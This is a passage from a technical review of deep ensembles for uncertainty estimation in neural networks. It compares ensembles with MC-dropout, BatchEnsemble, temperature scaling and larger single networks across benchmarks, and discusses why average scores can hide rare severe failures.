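The ensemble had a lower NLL than MC-dropout on eight of the ten datasets. The difference is smaller than the margins of error on the other two, and also on two of the eight, Boston housing and the power plant. But the ensemble's root mean squared error was higher than MC-dropout's on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which depends on the predicted variance as well as the predicted mean. Their other results mostly support this explanation. Five networks trained on squared error alone had a lower error than the ensemble on the energy data (1.61 instead of 2.09) and the protein data (4.49 instead of 4.71), but a much higher one on the yacht data (2.78 instead of 1.58).

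As on the Boston housing data, part of the ensemble's lead comes from the learned variance. On the energy data, a single network that predicted its own variance had an NLL of 1.61, compared with 1.99 for MC-dropout, and an ensemble of five such networks lowered it to 1.38. On the naval data, a single network scored −5.65, so adding the other four did not improve the score.

### ImageNet and the number of networks

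In a larger test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained up to ten copies of the image classifier Inception on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network dates from the mid-2010s, so its error rates are now only of historical interest, but the effect of adding each network is still informative.

| Networks | NLL | Wrong first choice | Right class not in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
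| 1 | 0.959 | 22.2% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 0.867 | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.836 | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.809 | 19.1% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.789 | 18.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second network lowers the NLL by 0.092, while going from five networks to ten lowers it by 0.020. In the formulas for squared error, the gain from averaging $M$ networks is proportional to $1 - 1/M$, so two networks give half the gain of an unlimited number. The NLL follows the same curve closely here, although it is not a squared error. If 0.092 is half the available gain, the formula gives 0.812 for five networks and 0.793 for ten, against measured values of 0.809 and 0.789. By the same calculation, even an unlimited number of networks would not bring the NLL much below 0.77.

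Smaller tests on images of digits gave similar results. Ensembles beat MC-dropout in accuracy, NLL and Brier score at every ensemble size. Adversarial training, the optional part of the method, helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

### Inputs from classes the networks never saw

A classifier trained on digits can only predict digits, even when the image contains a letter. Every prediction is wrong in that case, so the best output spreads the probability over many digits. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letter images of the same size. They measured the entropy of the averaged prediction. With ten classes and natural logarithms, entropy ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 2.30 (all digits equally likely).

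Adding networks to the ensemble raised the entropy of its predictions on letters, much faster than adding passes did for MC-dropout. For a cluster of letters, MC-dropout's entropy stayed near zero, meaning that it assigned almost all the probability to a wrong answer. Ensembles also gave more uncertain predictions than MC-dropout when trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. In a third test, networks were trained only on the dog breeds in ImageNet, and the uncertainty of their predictions on other pictures again increased with the size of the ensemble.

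Confident errors can remain even when average entropy is higher. Suppose a digit classifier gives 950 letters an entropy of 1.8 and 50 letters an entropy of 0.02. Its average entropy is 1.71, but it assigns more than 99% probability to a wrong digit for each of those 50 letters. A classifier that gives every letter an entropy of 1.2 has a much lower average, but it can't assign any digit a probability above about 0.72. The first classifier would rank higher on average entropy, though the second makes no severe errors.

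When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ranked the letters by how much the ensemble's members disagreed, the members agreed most on I and some forms of J, which look like the digit 1. Reading these letters as a 1 may be excusable, since a person who expected digits would also read an I that way. But adding more networks is unlikely to help with such inputs, because every new member learns what a 1 looks like from the same images.

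Another test was closer to practical use. In it, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. On a mixture of digits and letters, MC-dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, and the ensemble's was considerably better. This test counts confident errors, but it reports them as a share of all answers above the threshold, so the few letters that look like digits can barely change that share when there are thousands of easy digits.

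### Data that shift by degrees

Letters and digits are an extreme contrast, whereas in use a model more often receives degraded images of familiar objects, such as blurred photographs. The comparison that did most to establish ensembles for this situation was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They tested image classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion to the test images, each at five levels of intensity. Distortion doesn't change the right answer, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured.

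The table gives the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) across the 80 combinations of distortion and level. The error is below the lower quartile for a quarter of the combinations and above the upper quartile for another quarter.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
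| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC-dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage is mainly in the hard cases. At the lower quartile, MC-dropout was slightly better on both datasets, and temperature scaling, which needs almost no extra computation, was also better on CIFAR-10. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's calibration error was less than half that of a single network on CIFAR-10 and about a third on ImageNet. Temperature scaling does worse there because it uses a constant fitted on clean images. Five members gave most of the ensemble's gain, although results still improved slightly up to 50. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong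 distortion.

However, the ensemble's calibration also got worse as the distortion increased. Ovadia and colleagues found this for every method and every kind of data they tried. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of the ensemble's calibration error was more than three times the lower quartile. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The single network's calibration error rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.323 at the highest level of distortion, and the deep ensemble's rose from 0.007 to 0.206. The ensemble was right on 57.5% of the distorted images. If its calibration errors were all toward overconfidence, the usual direction under shift, its average confidence was about 78%.

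The ranking of methods also depended on the data. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the best method was stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian approximation that learns a mean and variance for every parameter. It was less accurate than the others on clean digits but was confidently wrong much less often on distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger datasets such as ImageNet. For text, they trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested them on posts about ten other topics. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the new topics.

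The ensemble did less well at predicting clicks on advertisements. This test shifted the data by replacing categories, such as the code for a website, with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the categories were random, after which MC-dropout overtook it. The ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, no better than a single network's 0.097. It could have a better Brier score without better calibration because the Brier score also improves when predictions separate likely clicks from unlikely ones.

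The clearest remaining failure was in genetics. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, which they did with about 80% accuracy, and then tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. That share depends on how many unknown bacteria are in the mixture, but a calibrated system would have been right on at least 90% of those predictions whatever the mixture.

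### From simulated streets to real ones

Artificial distortions are convenient but may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained networks only on computer-generated street scenes and tested them on photographs taken from real cars. They also increased the number of networks and the number of MC-dropout passes together, and repeated the experiments with different sets of networks to see how much the results varied.

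One task was regression. A camera image comes with laser measurements of distance for about 4% of the pixels, and the network has to estimate the distance everywhere. Each member predicted a mean and a variance, so this was a full deep ensemble. The researchers scored the uncertainty in two ways:

- **Ranking:** They removed pixels in order of stated uncertainty and compared how fast the average error fell with the best possible order, which removes the largest errors first. A model can get a perfect score here while understating all its uncertainties, provided the order is right.
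- **Coverage:** They computed prediction intervals at 100 levels, from very narrow to very wide, and measured how far the share of true distances inside each interval was from the intended share.

Ensembles beat MC-dropout on ranking at every size, though both improved at a similar rate. They differed more in coverage, which moved closer to the intended level as networks were added to the ensemble but further from it as MC-dropout used more passes. Coverage depends only on whether each pixel falls inside its interval, so a distance that is wrong by four standard deviations affects it as much as one that is wrong by forty.

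In the other task, the network labelled each pixel with a class such as road, car or pavement. The ensemble's calibration error dropped steeply as the first few members were added and then levelled off, while the predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the $2V$ identity for squared error. MC-dropout was still somewhat overconfident with 16 passes.

Gustafsson and colleagues also examined whether ensembles approximate Bayesian inference, using two toy problems small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method whose samples come close to the true posterior. The ensemble's predictions were consistently closer to this reference than MC-dropout's, including in regions without training data. When the ensemble's members were trained with a different algorithm, two sampling methods faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than the ensemble on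 the regression problem, but they had 256 times as much training as each member. The networks had only ten units per hidden layer, so the results may not carry over to large networks.

### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

Hoffmann and Elster's correction, which adds a narrow Gaussian around each member, might help where the members agree and are wrong. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at scale in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained each model 30 times and drew ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from these runs. The data were two sets of photographs, film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and molecules whose energy the network had to predict along with a variance. They then turned every trained network into a Bayesian one in several ways. One method puts a Gaussian around the parameters of the last layer only. Another, called SWAG,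 continues training and fits a Gaussian to the parameter values that the network passes through. The average of those values, without the Gaussian, gives another ordinary network for comparison.

For each dataset and random draw, they ranked five methods by the average log-probability of the test outcomes. This score is the NLL with its sign changed, so ranking by NLL would give the same order. The table shows average ranks for four of the methods, where 1 is the best possible and 5 the worst.

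| Members | Plain ensemble | Averaged parameters | SWAG | Gaussian on last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The Bayesian treatment improves a single network but usually makes an ensemble of 20 worse. The plain ensemble overtakes SWAG somewhere between five and ten members, so SWAG can still be worth the extra work at the usual size of five. Some of the large Bayesian ensembles did marginally better than plain ones, but only on the molecules. SWAG differs from parameter averaging only in its Gaussian, which made the ranking worse with ten or twenty members.

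These ranks are all for data like the training data. On unfamiliar data, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on objects, the Bayesian ensembles did slightly better than the plain ones, but Jordahn and colleagues found that this gain often came with worse predictions on familiar data. One possible reason is that the Gaussians make predictions less certain everywhere, which would help on unfamiliar inputs and hurt on inputs the ensemble already predicts well.

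### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers have proposed many methods that imitate a deep ensemble at a lower price. Wen, Tran and Ba introduced one of the best known, BatchEnsemble, in 2020. All members share one matrix of weights $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ has only two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In effect, each member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240, only 1.6% more than a single network. The members can also run together in a single pass.

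Two groups reached opposite conclusions about BatchEnsemble in 2026. Zamyatin and colleagues found that it behaved like a single network. Its calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.032, compared with 0.034 for a single network and 0.007 for a deep ensemble. At the highest level of distortion, its error was 0.308. The reason was a lack of diversity among its members. Their disagreement measured 0.002 on clean images and 0.008 on distorted ones, compared with 0.037 and 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical predictions and weights. MC-dropout, which also trains only one network, did better than BatchEnsemble on both clean and distorted photographs.

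Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on tabular data and time series in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, and concluded that it matched deep ensembles with far fewer parameters. Their regression models predicted a mean and a variance. One test used Californian house prices, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with extreme values of two input variables kept out of the training data. On the shifted test data, the root mean squared error was about 0.18 for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, and about 0.54 for a single network and for MC-dropout. The deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood, with BatchEnsemble close behind.

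The two methods nevertheless predicted very different variances in this test. The spread among the deep ensemble's members rose from 0.001 on familiar data to 0.386 on shifted data, while the spread among BatchEnsemble's members rose from 0.001 to 0.073. By the ambiguity decomposition, the average squared error of the deep ensemble's members on shifted data must have been about 0.42, which is the ensemble's squared error of 0.03 plus the spread of 0.39. The individual members were therefore very inaccurate, but they erred in different directions, so averaging removed most of the error. The ensemble's total variance of 0.417 was 13 times its squared error, which made its intervals far too wide on average. BatchEnsemble's smaller variance of 0.111 was closer to its squared error, though still more than three times as large.

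Both studies found less disagreement in BatchEnsemble under shift, but they differ on how much this matters. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. On a diabetes dataset, Blørstad and colleagues found almost no difference between BatchEnsemble, a deep ensemble and MC-dropout, but a substitute can easily match a deep ensemble where the ensemble itself helps little. Network size may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues obtained their good results on images with wider and deeper networks, trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. They suspect that the larger networks account for much of the improvement. Neither group has measured BatchEnsemble's disagreement in that original setting, so the question remains open for large image models.

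Gillis and Trappenberg list other substitutes that require less training, including snapshot ensembles and networks that share their early layers but have separate final ones. A snapshot ensemble saves several versions of one network during a single training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the training steps. Gillis and Trappenberg judge that methods whose members reach separate solutions, as those of a deep ensemble do, consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

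Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an exception in the benchmark tests, because some methods that need only one pass through one network also rank among the best at it. These methods measure how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training examples. They do not rely on disagreement, so they could flag an input on which all members of an ensemble agree. They would probably still miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a training class, as the letter I resembles a 1.

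## Comparisons that isolate the effect of ensembling

Most of the benchmark tests compared an ensemble with a single network of the same kind as its members. But the ensemble has more parameters, takes more computation to train and is usually more accurate, and any of these could explain some of its advantage. To isolate the effect of using several networks, a comparison has to hold another factor equal, such as accuracy or the correction that users apply after training.

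### Temperature scaling before comparing

The cheapest such correction is temperature scaling, which puts a constant $T$ into the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. With $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The user chooses $T$ on held-out data, usually as the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). An ensemble has no single set of scores, but the logarithms of its averaged probabilities $\bar{p}_k$ can serve as scores, which gives

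$$p_k = \frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}.$$

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that temperature scaling should be applied to image classifiers before their uncertainty estimates are compared. A method whose probabilities are all slightly too extreme gets a poor NLL, even though dividing its logits by a single constant would correct them. Without this correction, a ranking of methods partly reflects how far each is from its best temperature. Ashukha and colleagues recommend the calibrated log-likelihood, the average log-probability of the correct class after temperature scaling.

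Ashukha and Lyzhov also introduced a common scale for ensembling methods, the deep ensemble equivalent score, which is the number of independently trained networks a deep ensemble needs to match a method's performance. In their example, a method that averages the predictions of 100 networks scores 5.0, so five independent networks would have done as well. Most of the popular methods in the study had to average dozens of predictions to match an ensemble of a few independent networks. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't remove the deep ensemble's lead over methods that imitate it with less computation. These results are for test images of the same kind as the training images.

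### Pool first, then calibrate

Calibrated members tend to form an underconfident ensemble in classification as well as in regression, where the $2V$ identity shows it. Suppose three networks each give one of two classes a probability of 0.8, are right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. When all three choose the same class, its average probability is 0.8, but it is correct 98.5% of the time. When one network disagrees with the other two, the average for the majority's class is 0.6, but the majority is right 80% of the time. The ensemble is more accurate than its members but badly underconfident. Applying a temperature of one third to the averaged probabilities turns 0.8 into 0.985 and 0.6 into 0.77, which removes most of the underconfidence. Calibrating the members separately would not help, because they are already calibrated.

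Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that standard ensembling does not in general improve calibration, contrary to a common belief. They propose pool-then-calibrate, which trains the networks separately, averages their predictions and then fits a single temperature by minimising a proper scoring rule. They report that this can halve the expected calibration error of a standard deep ensemble when training data are scarce. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves that calibrated members are not enough for a calibrated ensemble. In its tests on CIFAR-100, ensembles performed well with badly calibrated members, but the ensemble itself needed correcting even when its members were well calibrated.

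These results are compatible with the benchmarks in which ensembles were much better calibrated than single networks, because averaging improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as they typically are on distorted photographs.

Pool-then-calibrate can make tail failures worse, though. If the averaged predictions are underconfident on the held-out data, the fitted temperature is below 1, which makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones. In the earlier example of five classifiers that share a mistake, the true class had an average probability of 0.016. A temperature of 0.8 lowers this to 0.006 and raises the NLL from 4.1 to 5.2. The same temperature applies to every input, so it suits typical inputs, where the members' mistakes are partly independent, but is too low for inputs where they all make the same mistake.

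### One larger network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a deep ensemble of image classifiers has any advantage over a single, larger network of similar accuracy. For each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, they used five networks with different seeds and combined them into ensembles of four or five. They also included more than 200 networks that other researchers had trained. Their shifted test sets included new photographs that other groups had collected by the original procedure (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2), photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes from another source (CINIC-10), and artificially distorted images.

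One comparison was between an ensemble of four 18-layer networks (ResNet-18) and a single wider network. The ensemble classified 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the wider network 94.28%. On the new images in CIFAR-10.1, the figures were 86.10% and 86.26%. The two models' Brier scores were the same to within the margin of error, at about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

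Methods with equal averages could still behave differently on individual images, so Abe and colleagues also calculated how much an ensemble and a bigger single network each improved on one ResNet-18, image by image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score. As a control, they made the same comparison between two ensembles of similar accuracy, and between two single networks, and found no significant difference from the main comparison. Ensembling and using a bigger network therefore largely help on the same images.

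The test of robustness relied on an earlier finding that, across many single networks, accuracy on familiar photographs closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, with the points lying near a straight line. A method is "effectively robust" if it does better on the shifted data than this line predicts. The ensembles were not effectively robust, since they lay on the same line as the single networks. Results for NLL and the Brier score were similar. On expected calibration error, ensembles did somewhat better than single networks on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two pairs of datasets, and a network's calibration error on familiar images is a poor predictor of its error on shifted ones anyway.

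This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who found that single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. But they increased the network's size, which does not always improve it, whereas Abe and colleagues matched performance. Abe and colleagues also gave more weight to natural shifts than to artificial distortions. Under the strongest distortions, even the single networks departed from the line, although their results still overlapped heavily with those of the ensembles.

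### Disagreement on unfamiliar photographs

Users of deep ensembles expect disagreement to warn them about unfamiliar inputs in a way that no single network could. To test this, Abe and colleagues used a measure of uncertainty that splits neatly into two parts. For a prediction with class probabilities $p_k$, let

$$U = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability. The $U$ of the averaged prediction equals the members' average $U$ plus the variance of their probabilities, added up over the classes. If one member gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, their values of $U$ are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 has a $U$ of 0.42, and the remaining 0.08 is the variance.

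As expected, the variance was higher on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted photographs on which the average member was equally uncertain. The variance was then almost the same on both, with a difference of about 1% in the main examples. It should still have been higher on the shifted photographs if disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity. The increase was larger in a few cases, such as one DenseNet ensemble on images with the heaviest noise, but not consistently across networks and datasets.

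For comparison with the ensembles, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points on one side of a number line. Its epistemic variance was much higher on the other side, where it had no data, even when they compared inputs with the same noise. The ensembles did not show this difference, so the researchers advise caution in reading the members' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and their average uncertainty as noise.

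When the individual networks are confident about an unfamiliar photograph, they therefore disagree no more, on average, than they do about a familiar one. This makes disagreement less promising as a way to catch confident mistakes. However, the experiment compared datasets rather than right and wrong answers. Photographs with the same average uncertainty can still differ in how much the networks disagree, and the ensemble might be wrong more often on those with more disagreement.

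### Where diversity comes from

All members of an ensemble learn from the same examples, so it is not obvious why they disagree. People often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. The valleys of this landscape, called basins, correspond to the modes in the Bayesian reading. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of networks from different places in this landscape. Networks with different random starting parameters ended in separate basins and made different predictions. Networks saved at several points along one training run, or sampled from the region around it, often had very different parameters but made similar predictions.

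Fort and colleagues plotted diversity against accuracy, because networks can easily be made more diverse by making them less accurate. New random starts reduced the correlation between members more than any of the popular methods of sampling around one solution. This helps explain why so many methods that need less computation perform only as well as an ensemble of a few independent networks. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that, after a certain point early in training, copies of a network that continue with different orderings of the data stay connected by a straight path of low loss. Members that share the first part of their training may therefore end up in the same basin.

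Networks in separate basins can make different predictions, but they will not necessarily do so. Several later studies found less disagreement than the separate basins would suggest, particularly among large networks.

### Forcing the members to differ

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles improve when their members are trained to disagree more, as they might if disagreement is what makes ensembles useful. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, training the members of each together with an added loss term that either rewarded or penalised disagreement. They used four versions of the term at various strengths.

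| Change to the training loss | Ensembles of small networks | Ensembles of large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 cases | Worse in 61% of 134 cases, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalty for disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 cases, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 cases |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training correctly classified 71.49% of the test images. The strongest reward for disagreement reduced this to 70.16%, and a mild penalty for disagreement reduced it to 71.37%.

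This happens because large classifiers are confident and correct on most images. If all members give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if some of them lower it, which makes the ensemble worse. Rewarding disagreement only on mistakes would avoid this, but training would have to identify in advance which test images the ensemble will get wrong. In practice, most of the images on which the reward increased disagreement were ones an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Small networks make more uncertain and mistaken predictions, so they can gain more from the reward.

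Regression is different because the outputs have no upper or lower limit, so one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Large regression ensembles did benefit from the reward for disagreement. The negative result therefore applies to the average scores of classifiers. The reward might still prevent some severe errors while lowering overall accuracy, which some users would accept, but the experiments did not count such errors.

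In a separate comparison of more than a thousand ensembles, Abe and colleagues found that the best ones had the most accurate members and very little disagreement between them. As they made the members larger, disagreement first grew and then shrank. In a simple model with random features, it peaked when the members became large enough to fit all the training data. The shrinking agrees with the theory of Dern and colleagues, in which the members' predictions converge as the members become wider.

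### Disagreement that disappears in larger models

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this loss of disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse. To start with a case where its cause is certain, he trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. He treated the average of each group as a single model and measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was worse at distinguishing house numbers from images like those in the training data.

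The 24 networks and their overall average were the same every time, so the total uncertainty could not change. What changed was the place of the disagreement, since

$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{disagreement between groups} + \text{disagreement within groups}.$$

Averaging predictions within a group hides variation between the individual networks. For numerical predictions from networks trained with independent seeds, the expected variance between the averages of groups of twelve is one twelfth of the variance between individual networks.

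Kirsch suggests that a wide network may resemble such a group, because its layers average over many units. In an experiment on handwritten digits, he trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, and varied the layers' width. The table gives the average disagreement, measured by the entropy difference introduced earlier, on digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column is the probability that a random picture of clothing causes more disagreement than a random digit.

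| Relative width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | Clothing ranks above digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% |
| 4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% |
| 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% |
| 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half, but the ranking improved slightly. A user who set an alarm threshold with narrow networks and kept it for wide ones would therefore miss more unfamiliar pictures, though this wouldn't matter to someone who only ranks inputs. Wider networks can also make the ranking worse. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that detection on CIFAR-10 got considerably worse with width.

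Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights, without retraining them. On clothing, their disagreement was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the original width. This disagreement within a single network is consistent with his explanation, but he says it does not prove that internal averaging causes the collapse.

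### Graph networks

The least favourable results come from networks that work on graphs, which are sets of connected points called nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road network. The usual type of graph network updates its description of each node in several rounds, using the descriptions of the neighbouring nodes. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) compared ensembles of five networks of this type with single ones on eight datasets. In regression, each member predicted a mean and a variance, so the regression ensembles were full deep ensembles.

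They measured the benefit as the ratio of the probability the ensemble gave to the true outcomes to the probability a single network gave them, $e^{\text{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}}}$. In published computer vision results, the ensemble typically gives about 20% more probability. (The ImageNet scores of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give 16% for five networks.) On graphs, the gain was below 1% in classification and usually about 5% in regression, where it reached at most roughly 14%. Ensembles of ten were barely better. When the researchers trained on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested on densely connected parts, accuracy fell, but the ensemble's gain stayed below 1% on one graph and below 3% on the other.

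Even these gains came mostly from the ensemble's slightly more accurate mean prediction, and had little to do with uncertainty. Vieira and colleagues combined that mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member, leaving out the spread among the members' predictions. On two of the three regression datasets in this test, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble. On the third, Chameleon, the spread contributed more, but the ensemble was worse calibrated than a single network, with a calibration error of 0.266 compared with 0.137.

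The full deep ensemble failed outright on a dataset of traffic speeds, where the task is to estimate the speed at junctions that have no measurement. The "constant guess" in the table predicts the same mean and variance everywhere.

| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
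| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble's mean predictions were clearly better than the constant guess, but its variances were so small that the constant guess had the better NLL. The single network's learned variance was already too small, and the predictions of the five networks differed too little to make up for it. The Gaussian process had an advantage because it assumes that speeds vary smoothly along roads, as they do in these data.

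The members computed nearly the same function with different parameters. Averaging those parameters into one network generally gave worse predictions than a single member, which suggests that the members were in different basins of the loss landscape.

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for tasks that concern individual nodes. Repeatedly mixing information from neighbours makes the predictions for connected nodes similar. Let $z_i$ be the prediction at node $i$, and measure roughness by the sum of squared differences across all connections:

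$$\mathcal{E}(z) = \sum_{\text{connected } i,j} (z_i - z_j)^2.$$

Suppose all members fit the training nodes exactly, and the expected roughness of their predictions is at most $\rho$. The variance between members, summed over all nodes, then satisfies

$$V_{\text{total}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that still fits the training nodes, and $\lambda$ is larger when the other nodes are well connected to them.

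If three junctions lie in a row and the measured speeds at the two ends are 50 and 52 km/h, the smoothest prediction for the middle junction is 51 km/h, with a roughness of $1 + 1 = 2$. For this graph, $\lambda$ is 2. If the networks' expected roughness is at most 2.5, the variance of their predictions for the middle junction is at most 0.25, which means a standard deviation of at most 0.5 km/h. This limit does not depend on the true speed there, so it would be the same if a traffic jam had reduced that speed to 20 km/h.

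The bound alone does not prove that disagreement must be small, because $\rho$ depends on training. It also does not explain why the Bayesian version of the same network did better on the traffic data. The 20% from computer vision is not a controlled comparison either, because those studies used other tasks and networks.

### What remains in favour of ensembles

An ensemble works with whatever network a user already has, and it reliably improves the average scores. Matching it with a single network means finding a larger architecture that performs as well, which Abe and colleagues acknowledge is not always straightforward. If a user's network is already the largest that fits on the available hardware, they cannot use a larger one, but they can still train several copies in parallel.

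When an ensemble and a single network use the same resources, which one performs better depends on the size of the networks. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so four networks take about as much storage as one that is twice as wide. Abe and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 in which the two options often performed similarly. One of them, by Kondratyuk and colleagues, describes cases where several small networks are more efficient. But Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) found that the advantage of an ensemble over a single network vanishes as the members become wider.

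Equal accuracy is also a demanding standard for a method valued mainly for improving a given network. Abe and colleagues do not dispute that an ensemble estimates uncertainty better than its members, but they found that a suitable larger network does too. They showed this for image classification, where a single network already outputs a probability for each class. An ordinary regression network does not output probabilities, so the finding does not carry over directly to regression.

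These comparisons matched or compared accuracy, NLL, Brier scores and calibration errors, all averaged over a test set, and none counted severe errors. A correlation of 0.81 between the improvements from an ensemble and from a larger network leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, which could easily include differences on the few images with the worst errors. The larger network might be confidently wrong on images where one member of the ensemble would have predicted a different class, or all the members might agree on a wrong class where the larger network is right.

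## Why average scores can hide rare, severe failures

Two models can have the same accuracy, calibration error and negative log-likelihood (NLL) even if one of them always fails on a particular kind of input. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes 10,000 times, each time with 99% confidence, and makes 100 mistakes. The mistakes might be scattered at random, or the classifier might be wrong on every photograph taken at night and right on all the others. In both cases, the accuracy is 99%, the expected calibration error is zero, the Brier score is 0.0099 and the NLL is 0.056, because these scores depend only on the stated confidence and the number of mistakes.

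### Calibration on average and within groups

The classifier in this example has average calibration but lacks conditional calibration, which requires the stated confidence to be right within each kind of input. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. If a model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer and 60% of them have it, the model is calibrated for that group. But it could be that everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

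They split the expected value of a proper score into three parts:

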